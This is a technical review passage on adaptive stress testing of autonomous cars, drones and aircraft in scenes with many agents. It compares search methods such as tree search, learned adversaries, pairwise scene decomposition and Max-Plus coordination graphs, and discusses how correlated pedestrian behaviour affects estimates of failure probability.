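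A search that controls each agent separately can remove irrelevant disturbances one at a time. For example, it replaces a bystander's pause with an ordinary step, reruns the simulation and keeps the change if the collision still happens. Removing nine irrelevant disturbances this way takes about nine more runs. With joint seeds, where one seed sets every agent's movement in a step, changing the seed to remove the pause would also redraw the movements that caused the collision.

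A high find rate in a crowded scene is thus weak evidence that AST has found the most probable failure, because the search may have found one of many much less probable collisions. Discounting the failures found in a crowded scene can also be a mistake, since an extra agent can create a new failure that is more probable than any in the smaller scene. The coordination failure among three aircraft may be an example.

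### Measured curves from 2025 and 2026

Very few recent studies of scenario search measure the effect of changing the number of agents. The three with the clearest figures all count failures or dangerous situations of any kind, so they provide little evidence of how much searching it takes to find the most probable failure.

Franco-Vivo varied the number of pedestrians from one to five on a straight two-lane road. A test counted as "interesting" if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. The test ended at that point, whether or not the car would have reacted in time. Each percentage comes from 500 tests. The last column applies the formula for independent pedestrians to the one-pedestrian result.

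| How pedestrians choose their movements | Interesting tests with one | Interesting tests with five | Expected with five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 17.6% |
| By reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| By planning ahead | 14.1% | 37.0% | 53.2% |

The results for random pedestrians are close to the formula, and the remaining gap could be due to chance because there were so few interesting tests with one pedestrian. The results for pedestrians that learn or plan fall well short of the formula. These pedestrians probably tend to succeed from the same favourable starting positions, so a second or third one adds less. With one pedestrian, learning produced four times as many interesting tests as random movement, but with five it produced fewer than twice as many.

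Random movement finds dangerous situations more easily in a crowd, but it isn't a good substitute because those situations involve people wandering in ways that real pedestrians seldom do. Franco-Vivo also scored how naturally the pedestrians behaved, and the penalty for five random pedestrians was more than five times that for five that planned ahead.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, tested swarms that fly past an obstacle. An attacker falsifies the GPS position of one drone by 5 or 10 metres. The other drones react to the false position, and one of them may hit the obstacle. The figures below come from 100 simulated missions for each combination of swarm size and GPS error.

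| Drones | Attacks found, 5 m error | Attacks found, 10 m error | Average search iterations, 5 m | Average search iterations, 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 49% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 36% | 59% | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 54% | 74% | 12.7 | 13.5 |

The success rate rises with the size of the swarm. Yao and colleagues attribute this to density, since larger swarms have less room to avoid the obstacle. The search also takes longer, but tripling the number of drones only doubles the number of iterations. At about two minutes per iteration, the average search with a 10-metre error goes from 14 to 27 minutes.

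The cost of the search grows far more slowly than exponentially because the attacker disturbs only one drone, however large the swarm is. For each pair of attacked drone and intended victim, the search has to find only two numbers, the start and duration of the false signal. The number of pairs grows from 20 with five drones to 210 with fifteen. A directed search is useful even for the smallest swarm, since choosing everything at random succeeded in only 8% of missions with five drones and a 10-metre error.

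*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept the density constant and varied the number of disturbed agents instead. Each scene contained one main adversary and ten background vehicles, and the method altered the paths of two, four or six of these. The tested cars crashed in 80.3%, 82.0% and 78.1% of the scenes respectively. Liu and colleagues suspect that six disturbed vehicles get in each other's way and behave so oddly that the tested car becomes cautious. Chance may explain part of these small differences, but the results show no sign that disturbing more vehicles helps.

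Other recent work also uses small scenes. *SimFusion* (2026) lets its search choose how many other vehicles to include, from two to four. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses few actors and identifies planning complexity and the computation needed for simulation as the main limits on larger scenes.

In the curves for pedestrians and drones, adding agents makes the scene more dangerous as well as making the search harder, so a rising success rate combines both effects. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) avoids this problem in a purely mathematical test by raising the number of random inputs from 2 to 20 while keeping the failure probability at 3.8 × 10^−8. A comparable test for AST would add agents while thinning out the traffic, so that failures in ordinary operation remained equally rare, and then count the runs the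 search needs to find the most probable failure.

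## Pedestrians around a car: a separate disturbance for each person

In a search over random seeds, each new seed changes everyone's movements at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares such a search with a neural network that sets each pedestrian's movements directly. The test scene is a car approaching a crosswalk on a two-lane road with no other traffic.

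The car follows a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a vehicle at a safe distance from the one ahead. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops for anyone who is crossing but ignores people who have not yet stepped onto the road. Koren and colleagues knew this made the car unsafe, but they wanted to show that AST could expose bad driving.

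### Six numbers for each pedestrian

At every step, the adversary sets six numbers for each pedestrian:

- the pedestrian's acceleration along the road and across it;
- the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, along and across the road;
- the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's position, again in both directions.

The joint disturbance is simply these lists placed end to end. Tree search used runs of up to 100 steps.

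| Pedestrians | Numbers per step | Numbers in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 600 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 180 | 18,000 |

The list grows only in proportion to the number of pedestrians, although the possible combinations still multiply.

### Scoring unlikely movements

The disturbance model is a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero for every entry, so an average pedestrian holds course and the average sensor error is zero. The reward measures how far a disturbance x lies from the mean μ with the Mahalanobis distance,

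M(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair of entries. Koren and colleagues set all the covariances to zero. With a mean of zero, the formula then reduces to

M(x) = √( x₁²/v₁ + x₂²/v₂ + … ),

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances. In AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*, the research group's published code for this kind of reward, the variance is 0.1 for acceleration along the road, 0.01 for acceleration across it and 0.1 for each sensor error. An acceleration of 0.3 m/s² along the road therefore has a distance of √(0.09/0.1) = 0.95. The same acceleration across the road has a distance of √(0.09/0.01) = 3, so the model treats it as much more unusual.

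Each step before the end earns −log(1 + M). A collision earns zero, and a run without one loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

In a Gaussian distribution, the log of the probability density is −M²/2 plus a constant. A larger M therefore always means a less probable step, but adding up −log(1 + M) over several steps can rank a less probable sequence above a more probable one, so the failure with the highest reward is not always the most probable. Suppose one pedestrian makes four mild movements with M = 1, while another makes a single sharp one with M = 4 and otherwise holds course. The mild sequence is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable, but its total reward is −2.77 while the sharp one's is −1.61, so the search favors the sharp one.

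The formula also combines all pedestrians' movements under one square root. If one pedestrian's movement has a distance of 3 and a bystander's has a distance of 1, the joint distance is √10, or about 3.16. The bystander's movement then reduces the score by only 0.04 points, compared with 0.69 if nobody else moves unusually. So when one person moves sharply, the formula does little to keep bystanders on a normal course.

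In return, the penalty grows slowly with the number of people. A random draw from the disturbance model is penalized about 1.2 points per step with one pedestrian and 2.7 with 30. With true log-probabilities, the penalty would be thirty times as large for 30 pedestrians as for one, and it could outweigh the miss distance.

### Tree search against a neural network

Koren and colleagues tested three scenarios. All pedestrians start out walking at 1.4 m/s, and the positions in the table are distances from the middle of the car's lane. A reward closer to zero usually means a more likely collision.

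| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | one | one | two, from opposite sides |
| Starting distance | 2 m | 4 m | 2 m and 5 m |
| Simulator calls, tree search | 491 million | 1.85 million | 1.61 billion |
| Simulator calls, network | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 1 million |
| Reward, tree search | −131 | −38 | −161 |
| Reward, tree search without sensor errors | −71 | −15 | −104 |
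| Reward, network | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |

The network earned a better reward than tree search in every scenario. Koren and colleagues also write that it needed less than 1% as many simulator calls, but in scenario 2 it needed 43% as many.

The call counts also favour the network, because the tree search figure is the average over 100 searches multiplied by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Compared with a single search, the network needed about a sixth as many calls in scenario 1 and a sixteenth in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2. One difference favours the tree search, since its count stops at the first collision, while the network's count runs until training has converged. Overall, the network is clearly faster only in scenarios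 1 and 3, the two harder ones, and its advantage there is much smaller than the table suggests.

Much of the difference in reward comes from sensor errors. A random seed almost never produces an error of exactly zero, so tree search accumulates small penalties at every step. The network learned to leave the sensors almost undisturbed. The reward exaggerates this benefit, because an error with M = 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.095 but the Gaussian log-density by only 0.005.

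Without the sensor errors, the network leads by 9 points in scenario 1, 13 in scenario 2 and 52 in scenario 3. The large gap with two pedestrians fits Koren and colleagues' explanation that a single seed sets both people's movements. In scenario 3, the car hits the pedestrian who started 5 metres away. In the tree search result, the other pedestrian also accelerates hard towards the far side of the road. In the network's result, this person turns slightly at the start and then walks on steadily, which incurs little penalty.

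Only the collision in scenario 2 is clearly the car's fault. The pedestrian walks almost normally, and the car reacts too late because it ignores people until they are on the road. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's field of attention beyond the kerb. They blame the pedestrians for the other two collisions, and an engineer can't tell from those what to repair.

### What the follow-ups changed

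The first network needed the simulator's internal state and had to be retrained for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a recurrent network, which uses a memory of its own earlier disturbances instead of that state. They also trained one version on a continuous range of starting conditions, described by five numbers that give the position and speed of the pedestrian and the car. Halving the range of each number gives 32 regions. They also changed the reward at each step to −M.

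| Search | Regions with a collision | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −145.8 |
| Earlier network, trained for each region | 29 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network, trained for each region | 30 | −125.5 |
| Recurrent network, trained once, started at each region's centre | 25 | −98.9 |
| Recurrent network, trained once, started anywhere in each region | 32 | −91.7 |

The network trained once found collisions with better rewards, but when started from the centres of the regions, it more often failed to find a collision than the networks trained for each region. The last row has an advantage because the search could keep the best of several starting points.

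Training one network for all starting conditions should be even more useful with several pedestrians. Each additional person adds three numbers to the starting conditions, so two pedestrians would give 256 regions and five would give 131,072. But Koren and Kochenderfer tested only one pedestrian.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) considered blame in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They tested a car with one pedestrian and counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken formal driving rules. In most of the collisions they found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

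In another test, two cars drove one behind the other towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. With the usual reward, tree search returned 25 failures, and in all of them the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. The new set of 25 contained 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, four in which the leading car braked too little, and six in which the second car came too close to the first, which cannot happen in a scene with only one car.

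### Two friends who cross together

Because the covariances are zero, the probability density of a joint disturbance is the product of the densities for each person. The model therefore assumes that pedestrians move independently of one another. This is plausible for two strangers who approach from opposite sides, as in scenario 3, but it fails for people who walk together.

Two friends are waiting at the kerb. In any given second, each steps onto the road with probability 0.10, and they nearly always go together. The last column shows the result of multiplying their individual probabilities.

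| In one second | Actual probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both step out | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only the first steps out | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Only the second steps out | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Neither steps out | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The product understates the probability of the shared step by a factor of nine and overstates the probability of a separation by the same factor. Suppose the car has two faults. It overlooks the second of two people who step out side by side, and it fails to brake if the first friend walks off without the other. The first fault is nine times as likely to cause a collision, but a search that uses the product rates the second as nine times as likely.

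The errors multiply over time. If a failure requires the friends to move together at three separate moments, and the product underestimates the probability of each shared move by a factor of nine, it underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 729. The probability of the most likely failure under the product is then no longer an upper bound on the probabilities of the others.

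Such dependence is common. *Probabilistic dynamics of small groups in crowd flows* (van der Laan and Corbetta, 2025) reports that up to 70% of people in public spaces walk in groups. It analyses more than six million pairs on a platform at Eindhoven's main railway station. Friends walking side by side usually kept 0.6 to 0.7 metres apart, even as the crowd grew denser. Pairs also walked more slowly than other people, and many moved into single file when they met a dense crowd that was standing still or coming towards them.

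Strangers affect each other too. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed pedestrians in Strasbourg and Nagoya and found that other people's behaviour strongly influenced the decision to cross, but at red lights the Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as the French to be influenced. In the *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* experiment, the presence of a walking person multiplied the odds of crossing by 4.58, which raises the probability from about 38% to 74%.

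A group can influence a pedestrian even when crossing is dangerous, the case that matters most in a search for failures. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) put 30 people in Spain and Australia at a virtual crosswalk with simulated pedestrians and an automated car. Participants tended to cross in the same gap in traffic as the group. The Spanish participants stepped out earlier when the group crossed daringly, even if the car was not going to stop in time. The Australians did so only when the car braked gently and stopped.

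### Modelling people who depend on each other

The smallest fix is to give Σ some nonzero covariances. Suppose both friends accelerate at two standard deviations from the mean. With zero covariance, the joint distance is 2.83 whether they accelerate in the same direction or in opposite ones. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 2.05 for the same direction and 8.94 for opposite directions, so the search strongly favors shared movement. A fixed correlation is still crude, because results from Strasbourg and Nagoya suggest that the strength of the influence depends on the place and the traffic light.

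A group-wise model can instead give each pair one shared acceleration. Ten people in five pairs would then need 50 numbers per step instead of 60, because each person still has four separate sensor errors. The smaller search can't find a failure in which one person turns back without the other, unless the model also allows small individual deviations. Van der Laan and Corbetta's measurements of speed, spacing and formation could supply realistic values, although people on a railway platform may behave differently from people crossing a road.

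Conditional models keep a separate choice for each person but let it depend on the choices of others. For two people, the joint probability is

p(x₁, x₂ | s) = p(x₁ | s) × p(x₂ | s, x₁).

In the example, the first friend steps out with probability 0.10 and the second then follows with probability 0.90, which gives the correct joint probability of 0.09. The adversary can still set one person's movement at a time, so it keeps the advantage of separate control.

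In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023) built a traffic simulator on this principle. A neural network trained on recorded traffic chooses the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians one after another within each time step, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. The simulator reproduced the way pedestrians walk in groups. They also found that the choices made within the same step matter much less once the network is given more than four earlier steps, presumably because those steps already show who is moving with whom.

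It takes less computation to make each person's movement depend only on past steps. In *MotionLM* (2023), which forecasts the movements of road users, and in the traffic simulator of *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026), the choices within one step are independent, but each depends on what everyone did in earlier steps. If the second friend follows the first after half a second, a model with steps of a tenth of a second can capture this. With one-second steps, both friends often move within the same step, and multiplying their separate probabilities again gives the wrong result. The crossing study's pedestrian model doesn't include even this dependence on past steps, because its expected acceleration is zero whatever the other people do.

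Dependence can also make people do opposite things. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, gives the example of one road user who yields while another proceeds. A model with a positive correlation between their movements would underestimate the probability of such an encounter.

Koren and colleagues left a more realistic pedestrian model to future work. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) searches for difficult encounters at a zebra crossing using a pedestrian model that imitates human perception, decision-making and movement. Its scene contains only one pedestrian, so it doesn't address how people influence each other.

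Even with a good joint model, scoring every combination of movements in a crowded scene takes too much computation. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) instead samples a few complete scenes and judges each agent's movement against what the others do in the same scene, on the grounds that momentum limits how much anyone can change course within 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A few scenes are enough to reject plainly irrational movements, which is the method's purpose. A failure search is harder because the collision may require two people to do something unusual at the same moment, which a few ordinary scenes will rarely include.

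## A left turn across four other cars: solving the scene in pairs

Another way to keep a crowded scene manageable is to split it into small scenes, solve each one thoroughly and combine the solutions. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) does this for an automated car that turns left at a T-junction while four other cars approach on the main road.

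AST looks for the single most probable failure, and a trained AST adversary tends to repeat one pattern, as in the truck tests. Warner and colleagues leave preventing this "mode collapse" to future work. Corso and colleagues want the whole distribution over failures, meaning the probability of each path given that it ends in a collision. A tester who samples from it sees every kind of failure as often as it would occur among real collisions.

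### Working backwards from the collisions

Let v(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s ends in a failure. It is 1 if s is a failure and 0 if the run has ended safely. In every other state,

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′),

where the sum covers all disturbances x, and s′ is the state that follows s after x. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards. It starts from the collisions, whose value is known, and works out the states one step earlier, then the states before those.

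Once v is known, the adversary picks each disturbance with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

It thus gives more probability to disturbances that are both ordinary and likely to lead to a collision. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels each v(s′) with the v(s) of the next step, so a failing path's probability is its ordinary probability divided by v at the start. This is the distribution that Corso and colleagues want.

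The pedestrian from the first section shows how this works. After "pause, pause", only a walk leads to a collision, so v = 0.90. After "pause, walk", only a dart does, so v = 0.02. One step earlier, after a single pause, v = 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.09. At the start, v is about 0.0072. The adversary begins with a pause in 99.9% of runs, then pauses again with probability 0.08 × 0.90 / 0.09 = 0.8 or walks with probability 0.2. About 80% of its runs are "pause, pause, walk", 20% are "pause, walk, dart", and one in 900 is the triple dart. All of them end in a collision, whereas AST would return only "pause, pause, walk".

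The method requires more of the simulator than AST does. The next state must depend only on the current state and the disturbance, and the search must be able to start the simulator in any state. A simulator that accepts only random seeds, or a tested program with hidden memory, such as the ACAS X prototype, does not meet these conditions.

### From five cars to four pairs

Corso and colleagues describe each car by its position along the lane (15 values), its speed (15 values), its turn signal (on or off) and its lane (one of two). That gives 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states per car.

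| Cars in the scene | States | Combinations of state and disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| The tested car and one other | 810,000 | 5.7 million |
| The tested car and four others | 6 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

A computer can easily store and update a table for one pair of cars, but not one for all five cars together. Corso and colleagues therefore solve four separate scenes, each with the tested car and one of the others. Adding another car on the main road would require one more table.

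All cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with added rules for the junction. The tested car has to give way to traffic on the main road. It judges from the other cars' turn signals where they are going, and from their current speeds whether it has time to cross. In each step of 0.18 seconds, one of seven things happens to each of the other cars:

| Disturbance | Probability per step |
|---|---|
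| None | 0.976 |
| Speeds up or slows down by an extra 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 each |
| Speeds up or slows down by an extra 3 m/s² | 0.001 each |
| Switches its turn signal on or off | 0.001 |
| Changes its mind about turning | 0.001 |

Corso and colleagues chose these probabilities by hand because they had no traffic data to base them on.

### Combining the four solutions

Each pair table gives a probability of failure v_i that ignores the other three cars. The estimate for the full scene is

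v(s) = w_0 v_base + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_3 v_3 + w_4 v_4.

A small neural network sets the weights w from the current state, so a car that has already passed the junction can lose its influence. A second network, the base network, produces v_base from the state of the whole scene and can learn effects that the pairs don't capture. Both networks learn from simulations of the full scene, in which the adversary acts on the current estimate. If a run ends in a collision, training moves the estimate for each state along the way towards a positive value, corrected for the adversary's choice of unusual disturbances. If the run ends safely, training moves the estimates towards zero.

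The weights always add up to 1, so the estimate is an average. If each of the four cars would independently cause a collision with probability 0.10, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34. No average of the four pair values can exceed 0.10, so the base network has to supply the difference. This kind of error does little harm if it shrinks the estimates for all possible next states by the same factor, because the adversary's choice depends only on their ratios.

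A collision that requires two of the other cars is harder to learn. All four pair tables may give it a value near zero, so the adversary rarely steers towards it and the base network is trained on few examples of it.

The idea of correcting pair solutions comes from Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to drive a car safely past a partly hidden crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians. They first had the car learn to avoid a single pedestrian, then combined the values for all pedestrians by a fixed rule and trained a network to correct the result. For each method, the table gives the average crossing time of the fastest version that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

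| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the values for all pedestrians | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Use only the value for the pedestrian most at risk | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Learn the full scene directly | 10.70 s | – |

Each method had one million training samples, so splitting the scene into pairs made better use of them than learning the whole scene at once. In their survey of validation methods, Corso and colleagues describe a similar correction for failure searches, which a network adds to the mean, maximum or minimum of the pair values. Unlike a weighted average, the result can be higher than all of the pair values.

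### What the search found

Normally in the five-car scene, the tested car waits for all four others and then turns. In the collision that Corso and colleagues show, the last car from the left switches on its turn signal but drives straight on. The tested car expects it to leave the main road, starts its turn too early and is hit after 3.42 seconds. An engineer could respond, for example, by making the tested car wait until a signalling driver also slows down.

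Corso and colleagues compare their method with plain Monte Carlo simulation, uniform sampling and the cross-entropy method. Uniform sampling gives all disturbances the same probability. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts probability towards the disturbances in the runs that came closest to failure.

| Method | Failure rate, two cars | Log-likelihood, two cars | Failure rate, five cars | Log-likelihood, five cars |
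|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | −0.311 | 0.0011 | −0.437 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.009 | −0.452 | 0.0027 | −0.436 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 | 0.033 | −7.374 |
| Dynamic programming, with combined pairs for five cars | 0.167 | −0.656 | 0.222 | −0.947 |

With five cars, the new method finds a collision in about one in five runs, 200 times as often as Monte Carlo and seven times as often as uniform sampling. These rates exclude the work of solving the pairs and training the networks.

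The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step. Uniform sampling picks each of the seven disturbances equally often, and their average log-probability is −5.27, close to the −5.29 in the table. Small differences therefore add up over a run. Over 19 steps, the length of the collision with the misleading signal, a path averaging −0.947 is about 16,000 times less probable than one averaging −0.437.

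That gap also measures how close the method comes to its aim of sampling from the true distribution over failures. Failures from Monte Carlo simulation are by definition samples from that distribution, so a perfect method would have had the same average log-likelihood. It would also have produced a collision in every run that started where one was possible. The method finds many fairly ordinary collisions, but its sample contains too many unusual ones.

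The experiment does not show how much the learned weights contribute, because Corso and colleagues did not test the four pair tables with a fixed rule such as the maximum. They also did not run AST on the same scene. The collision they show involves only one misleading car, so that car's pair table may have been enough to find the collision without the base network.

### Disturbing one car per step

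Solving the pairs reduces the number of states, but the adversary still chooses among 7^4 = 2,401 joint disturbances in the full scene. Corso and colleagues let it disturb only one car per step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28 choices. Four of these are the same "no disturbance" choice, so only 25 are distinct.

They acknowledge that this makes the possible failures less complex. How much is lost depends on how often two cars would do something unusual in the same step. The last column gives the share of steps in ordinary traffic in which two or more cars are disturbed, according to their probabilities.

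| Other cars | Joint choices | Different choices with one car per step | Ordinary steps ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 282 million | 61 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 2 × 10^25 | 181 | 16% |

With four cars, the restriction removes 99% of the choices but very little of what happens in ordinary traffic. Only about 6% of ordinary 19-step runs contain a step it forbids. With 30 cars, it would forbid about one step in six.

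Some failures only shift in time. Suppose the tested car turns too early only when one car from the left and one from the right both signal falsely. An unrestricted adversary could switch on both signals in step 8. A restricted one could switch on the first in step 7 and the second in step 8, and from then on the scene is the same unless the tested car has already reacted to the first signal. If the restricted adversary instead waits until step 9 to switch on the second signal, the turn begins 0.18 seconds later. Both restricted versions are as probable as the unrestricted one because they contain the same disturbances.

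The restricted search misses other failures altogether. Suppose the tested car's software can register only one changed turn signal per step. Two approaching cars are signalling a turn, but both decide to go straight and switch their signals off in the same step. The software registers one change and misses the other, so the tested car turns in front of the car whose change it missed. If the signals change one step apart, the software registers both and the tested car waits, so the restricted search can never find this fault.

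The fault may not be negligible. Two signals change in the same step in about one in 9,000 ordinary 19-step runs, while Monte Carlo simulation produced a collision in about one run in 900. If every simultaneous change led to a crash, the number of collisions would rise by about a tenth.

Long manoeuvres are a third case. If two cars each have to accelerate by an extra 3 m/s² for ten steps, a restricted adversary has to alternate between them, and each gains 2.7 m/s instead of 5.4. The disturbance model gives those 20 accelerations a probability of 10^−60, so a search for likely failures would rarely choose them anyway. But that probability is unrealistically low, because a driver who presses the accelerator usually holds it down for longer than one 0.18-second step. If a single disturbance started a two-second acceleration, the manoeuvre would be far more probable, and a restricted adversary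 could start the two cars' accelerations one step apart.

### When pair solutions mislead

A pair table is based on how the tested car would behave if only one other car were present. Suppose the tested car, alone with a distant car, would start its turn immediately, so the distant car could cause a collision by speeding up now. In the full scene, the distant car passes while the tested car is still waiting for three nearer cars, so the pair table greatly overstates the danger.

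The tables also leave out how the other cars affect each other. If two cars approach from the left and the first one brakes, the second has to brake too. The second car's table doesn't include the first car, so it predicts that the second car will reach the junction earlier than it actually does.

Pairs can also understate the danger. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, simulate three air taxis that start in positions from which any two of them could avoid each other. With all three present, they come too close despite trying to keep apart, because the turn that avoids one neighbour conflicts with the turn that avoids the other. Control engineers call such a starting position a "leaky corner". In a failure search, every pair value there could be near zero while the true probability of failure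 was near 1, and only the base network could correct the error.

Choi and colleagues also say that an aircraft avoids this problem if it has at most one neighbour within a certain range. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, that range is 4,600 feet. An aircraft can keep its distance from a neighbour beyond this range, whatever the neighbour does. A tester could use a similar range to decide where pair solutions are good enough and where to simulate larger groups. However, the condition protects only the aircraft in the middle, since its neighbours may still get in each other's way, and a busy junction will often have several cars within range at once.

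*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that pairwise rules can keep a whole group safe. The proof first shows that each agent satisfies the rules for all its neighbours at once. Since both agents in every pair follow the same rule, no two agents collide. The first step fails in a leaky corner, where no available manoeuvre satisfies all the rules.

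### Later uses of the method

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, use the same kind of learned weights to combine solutions for earlier versions of a tested system. In one test, a car with a blind spot meets a pedestrian, and the blind spot shrinks from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. Combining earlier solutions could reduce the training needed for a new version, whereas continuing to train the old solution often gave a worse result than starting again. The approach might save a tester from solving every pair again after each software update, but their driving tests involved only one pedestrian.

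Other researchers also work with a distribution over failures, but without splitting the scene into pairs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains an adversary whose disturbances depend on the state of the whole system. On four test problems, this method estimated the probability of failure more accurately than Monte Carlo simulation and earlier sampling methods.

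Pairs are also useful for judging simulated traffic. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains a traffic simulator with one realism score for how a car fits the scene and another for how it interacts with each neighbour. When two cars collide, that pair gets the low score, which shows where the behaviour went wrong. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer hoped to use their learned weights similarly, to see which car had caused a failure.

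*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) tests all the cars in a scene together instead of in pairs. In its opening example, an automated car avoids a pre-programmed one, but two automated cars with the same starting points and destinations as that pair collide because each reacts to the other. The search looks for scenes with many different interactions and as few cars as possible. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and another car, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely reason. The search can find failures involving three or more cars that solving each pair separately would miss, but it does not estimate how probable those failures are.

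## Tree search for the joint choices of up to 48 drones

Solving each pair of cars separately leaves out the other cars. Factored-value MCTS with Max-Plus instead simulates all agents together and splits only the search's value estimates. Choudhury and colleagues published it in 2021 as a planning method for cooperating teams, such as delivery drones, and did not use it to look for failures. Steering many agents towards one failure is the same kind of problem, so a search that can choose a good joint move for 48 drones might also choose a joint disturbance for 48 pedestrians or aircraft.

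### The coordination graph

With an edge between any two agents whose choices affect each other's value, the search approximates the value of a joint choice a as

Q(a) = Σ Q_i(a_i) + Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j),

where the first sum covers all agents and the second covers all edges.

In an invented example, drones A, B and C fly near a fourth drone, whose avoidance software is under test. In one step, each of the three either holds its course, which has a value of 0, or turns, which subtracts 2 points because a turn is improbable. If A and B both turn, they squeeze the tested drone, and the greater chance of a collision adds 5 points. If B and C both turn, the increase is 3 points. A and C have no edge between them.

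| Drones that turn | Value of the joint choice |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one | −2 |
| A and C | −4 |
| B and C | −1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| All three | 2 |

The best joint choice is for all three to turn. A search that started with all three on course, changed one drone's choice at a time and accepted only improvements would never find it, because any single turn lowers the value.

### One round of Max-Plus by hand

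Max-Plus looks for the best joint choice without listing them all. It passes messages along the edges of the graph. The message from agent i to agent j contains one number for each choice j could make, namely the most that i and the agents beyond it can add if j makes that choice:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ Q_i(a_i) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ μ_ki(a_i) ],

where the last sum covers the messages to i from its neighbours other than j.

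The message from A to B lists the most A can add for each of B's choices. If B holds its course, A does best to hold too, which adds 0. If B turns, A can add 0 by holding or −2 + 5 = 3 by turning, so the entry for turning is 3. The message from C to B is computed the same way. B's message to A then includes the value from C's message. If A turns, B's best choice is also to turn, which gives −2 + 5 + 1 = 4, where the 1 comes from C's message.

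| Message | If the receiver holds course | If the receiver turns |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 |
| C to B | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 4 |
| B to C | 1 | 4 |

Each drone now adds its own term to the messages it has received. For B, holding gives 0 and turning gives −2 + 3 + 1 = 2. For A, holding gives 0 and turning gives 2, and for C the totals are 1 and 2. All three therefore turn, and each total of 2 equals the value of the best joint choice.

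One round was enough because the graph is a chain and the messages from its two ends were sent first. On any graph without cycles, Max-Plus reaches the exact answer after finitely many rounds. In a triangle, a message can travel around and return to the agent that sent it, so the algorithm counts the same value more than once and may never settle. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by damping, which blends each new message with the previous one, but damping is not guaranteed to work on every graph. Choudhury and colleagues stop after a set number of rounds.

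### Exact elimination and its cost

Variable elimination always finds the best joint choice for the given values. It removes one agent at a time and records the best value that agent could achieve for each combination of its neighbours' choices. In the example, the best value for B is 0 if A and C both hold, 3 if only A turns, 1 if only C turns and 6 if both turn. After subtracting 2 points for each turn by A or C, the highest total is 6 − 4 = 2, as before.

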